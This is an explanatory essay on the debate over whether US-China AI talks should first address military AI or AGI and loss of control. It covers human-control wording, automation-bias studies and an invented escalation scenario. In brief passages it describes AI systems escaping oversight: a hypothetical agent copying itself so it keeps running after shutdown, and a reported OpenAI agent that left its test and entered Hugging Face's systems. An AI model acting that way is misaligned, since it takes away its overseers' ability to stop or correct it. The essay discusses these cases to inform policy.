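# Military AI or AGI first: the debate over the agenda of US-China AI talks

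## The US-China talks on AI and the terms they use

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and their governments have talked on and off about the dangers of AI since 2023. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or misuse. Analysts disagree about what the dialogue should take up first. Some want diplomats to start with the AI that armed forces already use. Others think the two governments need to reach agreement on the risks of far more capable AI before anyone builds it.

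These are the main meetings so far:

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to hold government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first such talks.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi issue a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump visits Xi.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Xi visits Trump, and the two governments agree on the dialogue and the channel.
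- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Another meeting should follow in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Most people would call a system AGI if it could do a tax accountant's job one week and a structural engineer's the next, learning each about as fast as a good recruit. Experts have no agreed test for AGI, so two who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree about whether it qualifies. A diplomatic promise that takes effect "when AGI arrives" therefore has no clear trigger.

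*Superintelligence*, a stage further along, means AI far more capable than any human expert in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, similarly defining it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". The range of abilities matters as much as their level. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 was not a superintelligence, because it could do nothing else. A superintelligence would outplay the champion and also outdo the best virologist and the best military planner.

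A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Because the term is relative, two governments can negotiate about frontier models without taking a view on whether AGI is near, which may be part of the term's appeal. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models would be near the top of the agenda, along with intellectual property protection.

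*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers copies itself to machines elsewhere, and the copies keep running after engineers shut down the original. If the engineers cannot find and stop the copies, they have lost control. A criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network is a different problem, which the field calls *misuse*, because the criminal controls the model throughout.

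The definition of loss of control does not require superintelligence. The runaway agent in the example needs only to be good at moving around computer networks and hard to find. However, people often discuss loss of control and superintelligence together. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

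### "Super Intelligence" is a name for all AI

The September 2026 dialogue has a misleading English name. The White House fact sheet on the summit called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, for AI of every kind. The name is therefore no evidence that the talks are about superintelligence in the ordinary sense of machines that outthink humanity.

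Trump pitched the term at the UN General Assembly that month, and on 29 September, a few days after Xi's visit, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the order did not change the legal definition. That definition comes from a US statute and covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. It includes spam filters and programs that predict when a lorry's engine will need repair. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That period ended in late November, and Giella was still citing the statute on 6 December.

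The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese state media did not adopt the term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement of the same deal by the state news agency Xinhua, refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and does not mention the American term. Two months later, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), again described Xi as talking about AI. Perhaps China agreed only that the United States could use the term.

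The confusion over terms has already reached the news. The summary of the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) refers to a coming dialogue on "superintelligence", written as one word. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had met Chinese officials to prepare the Washington summit, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was describing a limit on military AI, which one camp wants to discuss before AGI, but he used a term that sounds like the other camp's subject.

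The title of the talks doesn't show their agenda, because the administration's definition of "SI" and China's term "AI" both cover targeting software and a future superintelligence.

### AI in armed forces, and what "human control" covers

*Military AI* is AI that armed forces use, and much of it is routine. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) lists uses that range from back-office work through intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to machines that manoeuvre and find targets on their own. The term covers a program that forecasts which spare parts a brigade will run short of, though diplomats have little reason to argue about that use. It also covers a drone that picks out a tank and completes its attack after jamming has cut its radio link.

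A *decision-support system* falls between those two. It is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. For example, an officer's screen might show forty possible targets in order of priority, which the software has drawn from drone video and intercepted radio traffic. She approves or rejects each one. If she has an hour, she can look at the footage herself, but with only four minutes she is mostly approving the software's judgement, even though the decision is formally hers.

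*Nuclear command and control* means the people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In outline, a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, a warning centre judges whether the signal is real, advisers brief the president, the president decides whether to strike, and any authenticated order goes out to the crews. AI could be used at any of these steps, but most likely at the early ones, because they involve sorting sensor data in very little time.

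*Human control* is the requirement that a person makes, or can stop, a given decision. In the drone example, the operator might approve every strike, or might watch and abort if something looks wrong. Or a commander might approve only the area and time, and leave the rest to the machine. A government could call any of these arrangements human control, though the weapons would be very different. The US and China have not defined how much control is enough, and their leaders' statements differ in scope.

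The narrowest wording comes from Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers the president's decision but not the software used earlier in the chain. Even a president with full control over the final decision could receive a false alarm from that software.

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, as reported by AsiaOne, covers far more acts and requires less of the human. He said no "major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved". An officer who presses a button because a screen prompts her to would count as involved. He did not say what makes an operation major.

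Xi's wording is the broadest. In Xinhua's account of the same meeting, he called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning weapons. Read literally, this covers civilian systems and applies to loss of control as readily as to drones. Both sides of the agenda debate can therefore quote it in their favour, and a negotiator who wanted to turn it into an obligation would first have to choose between them.

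### Kinds of talks and kinds of agreement

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and call talks between officials *Track 1*. The 2024 Geneva talks were Track 1. So was the September 2026 meeting between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where, according to Lonergan, US officials proposed the dialogue.

*Track 2* means unofficial talks between experts, typically academics, think-tank researchers and retired officers. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue of this kind on AI and national security since 2019. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they are freer to try out definitions or discuss awkward scenarios, and they can pass useful results on to officials. Talks that also include serving officials in a private capacity are called Track 1.5. Only officials can bind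 a government or open a channel between governments, so the dispute about what should come first is mainly about Track 1.

Officials could agree on confidence-building measures or arms control. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as notification, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Under *arms control*, states accept restrictions on what they may build, deploy or do, and usually some way of checking that the other side complies.

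The Cold War produced both confidence-building measures and arms control. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 so that their leaders could reach each other quickly, but this did not remove any missiles from service. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to allow inspections to verify this. For AI, telling a rival in advance that an exercise will include autonomous drones would be a confidence-building measure, while capping the number of those drones, with inspections, would be arms control.

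Lonergan groups the 2026 dialogue and incident channel with the hotline. Neither would restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and neither includes enforcement or verification. The Trump administration does not want the talks to grow into much more. Kratsios wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

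Confidence-building measures suit rivals because they require little trust. A government can agree to send warnings without giving up weapons or opening its laboratories. For the same reason, it can stop sending them at any time, and the other side may not find out until it needs one.

### Little time and little trust

AI has to compete with other issues for a place on the agenda at these meetings. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions it in a single sentence, alongside trade, narcotics, the repatriation of migrants, online fraud and Taiwan. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the official AI talks before the Washington summit took place during consultations on economic and trade issues. The lead officials on both sides work mainly on the economy.

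The two governments also don't trust each other much. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent praised the understanding on military decisions, but in the same interview he warned that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

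Officials in that position can work seriously on only a few subjects, and each one takes time from others. The debate is over whether they should first address the risks of the AI that armed forces already use or those of far more capable AI still to come.

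## The proposal to put present military AI ahead of AGI

Three months after the Geneva talks, Mathew Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong (2024) urged American and Chinese officials to discuss the AI that armies already use rather than AGI. Their article, *Navigating AI Competition*, appeared in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. The two researchers, from the Taejae Future Consensus Institute in South Korea, called AGI a "suppositional" scenario and warned against speculating about it or trying to regulate it. Armies already had working systems, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, which picks out objects in drone footage, and Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants.

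Yeo and Jeong want officials to begin the talks by establishing what people do in military AI today, how large their part is and how it could grow. Only then would the officials discuss what both countries ought to do. Yeo and Jeong think the greatest risk "perhaps lies not in AI itself, but in human action involving AI".

Yeo and Jeong's worked example is a human-in-the-loop agreement, which would require a person to approve an action before a machine carries it out. They admit that diplomats have made little progress toward one. They instead suggest a "partial" agreement, in which officials go through a military decision step by step and say what the human operator may do at each point. In a strike on a radar site, for example, software might find the radar in satellite images, match it to a known type, propose a weapon and set a time. The two governments might agree that a person must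 confirm the match and order the strike, but let the software choose the weapon. The agreement would cover only part of the process, but each side would know what it had agreed to.

They hoped this work would start in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The United States endorsed the document that came out of the summit, but China did not.

### Five premises

Yeo and Jeong don't set their argument out in steps, but it seems to rest on five premises:

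1. Military AI is dangerous now.
2. AGI is speculative.
3. Officials can answer concrete questions about who decides what.
4. Fear of AI's risks will not stop either country from developing it.
5. Small agreements build the trust that larger ones need.

To argue that military AI is already dangerous, Yeo and Jeong mostly list systems in use. They also cite a prediction by General Mark Milley, formerly the top US military officer, that a third of the US military would be robotic by 2039. This is evidence that armies use a lot of AI and will use more. For the danger itself, they rely on the claim that unrestrained competition could speed up an arms race. They give no case in which AI started or worsened a crisis.

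The essay assumes that AGI is speculative. It offers no forecast or definition, and it doesn't say what the models of 2024 lacked. Elsewhere it calls AI a black box that "may ultimately resist complete human control", which is close to what people who worry about loss of control believe, but it uses this point only to argue that nobody can reliably measure which country is ahead.

Supporters of the proposal use the human-in-the-loop example to argue for concrete questions, and experts in the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had already shown that some such questions have answers. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written shortly before the Geneva talks, reports that the two teams agreed that people must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight. The teams made slower progress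 on definitions. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions each government had published and did not try to write shared ones.

Officials would find some of Yeo and Jeong's questions harder to answer than the experts did. If officials honestly described how much their officers now check the software's work, a rival would learn how fast their forces can fire and where they might make mistakes.

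Yeo and Jeong's one reason for thinking that fear won't stop development is that both countries have gained a great deal from AI. This is plausible, but it counts against discussing AGI only if the talks aim to halt work on it. Governments could also use the time to compare safety tests or agree on whom to call when a model escapes. The same reason applies at least as well to military AI, whose battlefield advantages they call "undeniable".

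They assume, as do many people who write about these talks, that small agreements build trust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-runs the Track 2 dialogue, comes closer to the reverse in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, arguing that confidence-building measures on AI depend on rebuilding basic trust, starting with how each country perceives the other. Some American sceptics accept that small agreements lead to larger ones and object for that reason. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits, which hurt whichever side honours them.

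### Why military AI and not another present danger

Even if all five premises hold, they don't apply only to military AI. Criminals who use a model to attack hospitals are also a present danger, and officials could ask concrete questions about them too.

Several writers have proposed near-term agendas of that kind. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts from both governments to compare how they test models for a short list of risks, including help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would start with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors.

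So the military agenda needs a sixth premise, that the two countries can make more progress on military AI than on these other subjects. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argue for it in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, just before Trump's trip to Beijing. They call military AI "the most tractable issue", reasoning that both governments want to avoid a war that neither intends and that their interests diverge more on other topics. Distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents hinders talks on misuse, companies from the two countries compete for the same customers, and the two political systems favour different answers to the social disruption that AI may cause.

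Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published soon after the Woodside summit of November 2023, takes nearly the opposite view, calling AI's effect on strategic stability "arguably the most difficult" AI problem for the two governments to discuss. Yet the roadmap puts military uses first among its topics because it identifies an agreement that would be easy to reach, a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed something very close to this in Lima a year after Woodside.

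MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima agreement was possible because each government had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did. On their account, the negotiators had to settle only when and where to announce it. If they are right, Lima is weak evidence that the two governments can reach agreements on military AI in general, since neither has given up a drone or a targeting program that it wanted to keep.

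A small poll had similar results. Before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for the talks on value and feasibility. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, found most of the experts through personal contacts. The seven former US officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The six experts from Track 2 and AI safety were more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk still ranked near the top, but so did AI-enabled chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors.

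This supports putting a nuclear item on the agenda, but it doesn't show that officials would make progress on conventional weapons, for which Kimmel reports no comparable result.

### Replace AGI, put military AI first, or use separate channels

Supporters of the military agenda also differ, often without saying so, on whether officials should drop AGI from the talks, postpone it or give it to different negotiators.

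Yeo and Jeong come closest to dropping AGI from the agenda, since they want military AI discussed "instead of" it. They aren't entirely consistent, because they also say officials should work out the human role "before any attempts to decipher AI itself", which might leave room for AGI later.

The Brookings roadmap takes a similar position but has a broader agenda. It recommends that officials set aside "intractable issues and nebulous concerns" and mentions a "potential robot apocalypse" among the many things people mean by AI. Besides military uses, it recommends work on sharing data about climate and disease, and on compatible labels for AI-generated content. It explicitly rules out US export controls and China's domestic surveillance as subjects, but not AGI.

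Stokes and Remler would put military AI first. They want Trump and Xi to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons, hand the details to working-level experts, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. An early question might be what the two navies should do if one country's autonomous drone ship hits the other's. The plan allows a later discussion of AGI but sets no date or event that would start one, so negotiators could follow it and still postpone AGI indefinitely.

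Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose dividing the work between channels. They would leave military AI "in the physical world" to existing defence contacts, including the Defense Telephone Link and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea and in the air. A new dialogue would handle other AI incidents, with military and civilian subgroups for cybersecurity. The drone-ship collision would go to the naval officers, while an AI agent that broke into a port's computers would go to the new body. Military AI and the risks of frontier models would then compete less for limited meeting time.

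This version depends on defence channels that have often failed. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the US defence secretary tried to use the telephone link during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Talks in existing forums can also get caught up in older disputes. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) commentary on adding AI to nuclear talks warned that governments could tie it to their other nuclear disputes, as Russia tied arms control to the war in Ukraine. Making agreement on one topic depend on agreement on another is called issue linkage.

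*AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, by two Chinese scholars, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu (2024), proposed an agenda that includes both AGI and military AI without ranking one above the other. One part covers the safety of the technology, including the control of "super artificial intelligence", and another covers its uses, including the militarisation of AI. The list is long and also includes unemployment and algorithmic bias, so officials with a day or two for talks would still have to decide where to begin.

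### Starting with nuclear weapons

Two American analyses from November 2026 narrow the military agenda to the place where AI meets nuclear weapons. They do so for different reasons.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is mainly trying to revive nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the countries reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a closing document. Meanwhile, interest in cooperation on AI has grown, and the centre wants to use that momentum to reduce nuclear risk. Its researchers think there might be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI topics or other nuclear topics. This is still a hypothesis, which they offer as the starting point of a new project.

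Supporters of the proposal also answer a common objection, that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. They argue that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt AI slowly, having to retrain people, rewrite doctrine and change routines. This is persuasive for nuclear command, where changes come slowly and after much testing. It is less persuasive for cyber operations, in which a small unit might be able to use a new model soon after getting access to it.

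The centre's argument also suggests that the two agendas can help each other. Part of the momentum the centre wants to use comes from worry about AI safety outside the military. If diplomats dismissed that worry as speculation, they might lose some of the political interest that makes a nuclear agreement possible.

Lonergan assesses the talks as confidence-building measures. She argues that both countries face a trade-off because they want the military advantages of AI but fear how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. As evidence of China's concern, she cites an official position paper from 2021 in which China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. She adds that China, unlike the United States, also sees AI as a danger to the regime and the Communist Party.

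Her reading fits a military-first agenda fairly well, since rival forces operating near each other can misread an exercise or a software fault at any time. But it doesn't imply that AGI has to wait, because a frontier model that escaped from a laboratory and attacked foreign networks could look like a deliberate operation by its home government. A warning through the incident channel might correct that impression.

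### The related argument about US strategy

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn agree that AGI gets too much attention in Washington. But they are writing about national strategy and do not recommend what American and Chinese diplomats should discuss.

Horowitz and Kahn object to the idea that the first country to build AGI wins the race for good. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. They also expect the gains from AI to come through slow adoption, as they did with electricity. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electrical in 1752, and well over a century later most homes still had no power outlets. Horowitz and Kahn therefore want the US government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its data and computing, and pay for academic research. They write that "racing toward a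 myth is not sound policy", but that officials shouldn't stop thinking about AGI.

People sometimes use this kind of argument to support the military agenda, but its implications for diplomacy are unclear. If AGI is a myth, diplomats have nothing to regulate. But a government that no longer believed in a winner-takes-all race would have less to lose by discussing frontier AI with its rival.

Jon Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argues for the premise that Yeo and Jeong assume. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He argues that judgement requires goals and commitments, and that computers don't care about anything. He wants security experts to study ordinary problems instead, such as commanders who expect too much of AI and stumble into long wars. His list of problems is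 useful even if his forecast is wrong. But people could lose control of a machine that doesn't care about anything if it keeps acting when they want it to stop.

### What has changed since 2024

Of the five premises, the one about AGI has held up least well. Xiao (2026) observes that leaders of frontier laboratories in both countries now talk openly about preparing for AGI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for urgent action on the risks that might arise on the way to AGI. In China, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have also discussed AGI in public. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which people leading the development of frontier models asked for government support to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Such people can be wrong about timing, and some profit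 from the excitement, as Lindsay points out, but negotiators can no longer simply dismiss the subject.

Some dangers associated with AGI have also appeared without it. Xiao recounts that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped its test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers eventually contained it with help from an open Chinese model made by Z.ai. Loss of control on that small scale is now as much a present concern as targeting software.

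Horowitz and Kahn's case has become outdated in a similar way. In 2025 they wrote that the best models still suffered from "shallow reasoning" and "brittle generalization", and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld the model from public release. Their point about slow adoption doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the 2025 models, and it has held up better.

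The premise about fear is still literally true, because neither country has stopped developing AI. But fear has had more influence than Yeo and Jeong expected, and the worries they wanted to leave out helped bring the two countries back to talks. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm over Mythos in both capitals led officials to explore reviving the talks that spring. By September, as the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit.

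The evidence on trust is less clear. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the nuclear statement as "a breaking of the seal", meaning that the two countries had shown they could do something together on AI. Little followed for a year and a half. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they weren't interested. The gap may therefore be due more to the change of government than to any weakness in the step-by-step approach.

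The evidence that military AI is a present danger has grown. Stokes and Remler point to its use in planning and targeting strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East, and by US forces against Venezuela and Iran.

The two agendas have become harder to separate. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes scenarios that American and Chinese Track 2 experts raised just before the Washington summit and wanted their governments to prepare for. In one, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. In another, it launches a military cyber operation. Either could leave the affected government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Yeo and Jeong would count either scenario as military AI, but it would also be a case of lost control if nobody had ordered the system to act.

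## How AI already in military use could start or widen a war

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets, but AI can cause a war only if a fault or misuse of the software changes what a government does, for example by making it shoot when it would otherwise have waited. Melanie Sisson of Brookings describes how this could happen in the essay collection to which Xiao also contributed. An AI system fails, or a government uses one provocatively, and the system causes damage. The damaged country then responds, perhaps with its own AI-enabled weapons, which can also fail.

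Four ways that AI could start or widen a war are discussed most often. An officer could accept a wrong warning or target recommendation. One side could mistake the other's automated cyber defence for an attack. Commanders could have too little time to think. Both sides could also take more risks because the machines involved have no crew.

### An officer accepts a wrong recommendation

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an airliner that has strayed off its route at night. Software compares the plane's speed, height and radio signals with stored examples and wrongly labels it hostile. The officer on watch sees a red symbol and a confidence score. The software has been right all month, and a second check would take two minutes that she may not have, so she confirms the label and the ship fires.

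*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Both have probably killed people, in incidents that predate today's AI. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

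To measure how people treat such advice, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aeroplanes and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

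People changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that after advice from an AI, people who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, people could switch to a right or wrong answer, so these figures measure how much they relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

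In the 2025 follow-up study, Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, AI knowledge and a few other factors. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials.

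This is fairly good news for armies, since it suggests that training may help. But the cadets were answering a survey, without enemy fire or a superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues also had to leave out the harder rounds, in which the picture completely hid one of the plane's features and nobody could check the advice by eye. An officer in a missile warning centre is in much the same position, because she can't see for herself whether the missile exists.

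### Automated cyber defence that looks like an attack

Military networks face more intrusion attempts than people can examine, so defenders let software block many of them. Blocking traffic inside one's own network is fairly safe, since the other side may not notice. The danger begins when defenders let the software act on computers outside their network.

AI software that defends a military network might find an intruder copying files from a naval supply system, trace the connection to a foreign server, and disable that server under a rule that officers approved months earlier. The intruder may have been using someone else's server, or the server may have had a second use that the software hadn't detected. If it also carried messages for an air defence unit, that unit's commander would see his communications fail during a crisis. He wouldn't know that an automatic response to file theft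 had caused the failure, and to him it would look like what an enemy would do just before an air raid.

Sisson lists accidental disruption of this kind among the events that could start an AI-powered military crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the same collection, notes that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Attacking such a link, or disabling it by mistake, could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the people responsible were thinking only about ships.

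There is no publicly documented case in which automated cyber defence set off a military exchange between two states. The risk also depends heavily on what governments let their software do. If a person has to approve every action outside the defender's own networks, most of the risk disappears, but the defence is slower.

### Less time to decide

AI can make an army much faster. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to find and select targets with about twenty people. Kahn and colleagues report that this team performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

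AI that speeds up the analysis of warnings could give commanders more time to decide. If a missile takes fifteen minutes to arrive and the staff needs ten to analyse the warning, the commander has five minutes to decide. Software that does the analysis in two minutes would leave thirteen. The extra time would make a mistake less likely, provided the analysis is sound.

AI makes the rival faster too, and *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes the problem this creates for nuclear forces. Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side, fearing that its missiles won't survive, then has a reason to use them early or move them out of their bases at the first sign of trouble. The stronger side may detect the movement and conclude that an attack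 is coming. Each government has less time to decide because of what it thinks the other could do, even if all the software works correctly.

Commanders may also use the time AI saves them to attack many more targets. An army that can prepare a strike in minutes instead of hours could use the extra time to check its targets, but in the war with Iran the United States mostly seems to have used it to attack more of them.

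### Machines without crews

The loss of a drone usually draws much less national attention than a pilot's death, so governments may send drones to places where they wouldn't risk a crew, and their rivals may be more willing to shoot at them. With enough drones around, small clashes become common, and one of them might escalate.

Past incidents give some support to the claim that governments treat crewed and uncrewed craft differently. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would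 have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

So having no crew aboard may make an incident more likely, but it also makes it easier not to retaliate. I don't think the net effect is clear from three cases, none of which involved AI that selected a target. AI complicates this further by letting one operator manage many drones, which means more encounters. And if a drone can attack after losing its radio link, the other side can't tell whether a person ordered the attack, and the drone's own government may not know for a while either.

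### An invented crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The following scenario is invented. It takes place on a night in March 2028, during a large Chinese military exercise around Taiwan.

- 02:10: Chinese forces jam the radio link of an American surveillance drone in international airspace. The drone follows its instructions for a lost link and turns for home, on a course that takes it towards a Chinese destroyer.
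- 02:14: The destroyer's captain can't reach the drone's operators. If the aircraft had a crew, he would send a fighter to look at it first. He shoots it down.
- 02:15: On an American destroyer 90 kilometres away, software detects the missile launch and classifies it as an attack on the ship. A fast missile could arrive in about 90 seconds. The watch officer accepts the classification, and the ship locks its fire-control radar onto the Chinese destroyer.
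- 02:17: No missile has arrived, but the American ship keeps its radar on. The alert has also switched cyber defences in the region to a setting in which they can act without approval.
- 02:19: Defensive software finds an intruder in the fleet's supply network and disables the foreign server that he is using. The server also carries traffic for a Chinese satellite ground station, which goes silent.
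- 02:21: Officers at a Chinese headquarters know that an American ship is aiming at theirs and that they have lost a link that carries missile warnings. Their decision-support system ranks an American first strike as the likeliest explanation.
- 02:26: They order mobile missile launchers out of their bases, so that a strike can't destroy them all.
- 02:34: American satellites detect the launchers. The president's advisers have to judge whether China is protecting its missiles or getting ready to fire them.

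The two countries have gone from a jammed drone to a nuclear alert in 24 minutes, though nobody wanted a war. Most of the decisions look reasonable given what each person knew. The software made one clear mistake, at 02:15, and the watch officer could have limited the damage by turning off the radar at 02:17.

Any estimate of how likely this chain of events is depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step, and nobody has measured those chances. Suppose five steps follow the jamming: the shoot-down, the false warning that an officer accepts, the damage to the satellite link, the misreading of that damage, and the movement of the launchers. If each has a one in five chance of following from the one before, the whole chain happens in about one of every 3,000 such encounters. If each has a one in two chance, it happens in one of 32, or about a hundred times as often. Sisson writes that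 experts have no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them.

### War games with experts and with language models

The simulation closest to the scenario above is the war game in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In the game, 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Regardless of their recommendations, the president then used the weapon, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to plan what to do next.

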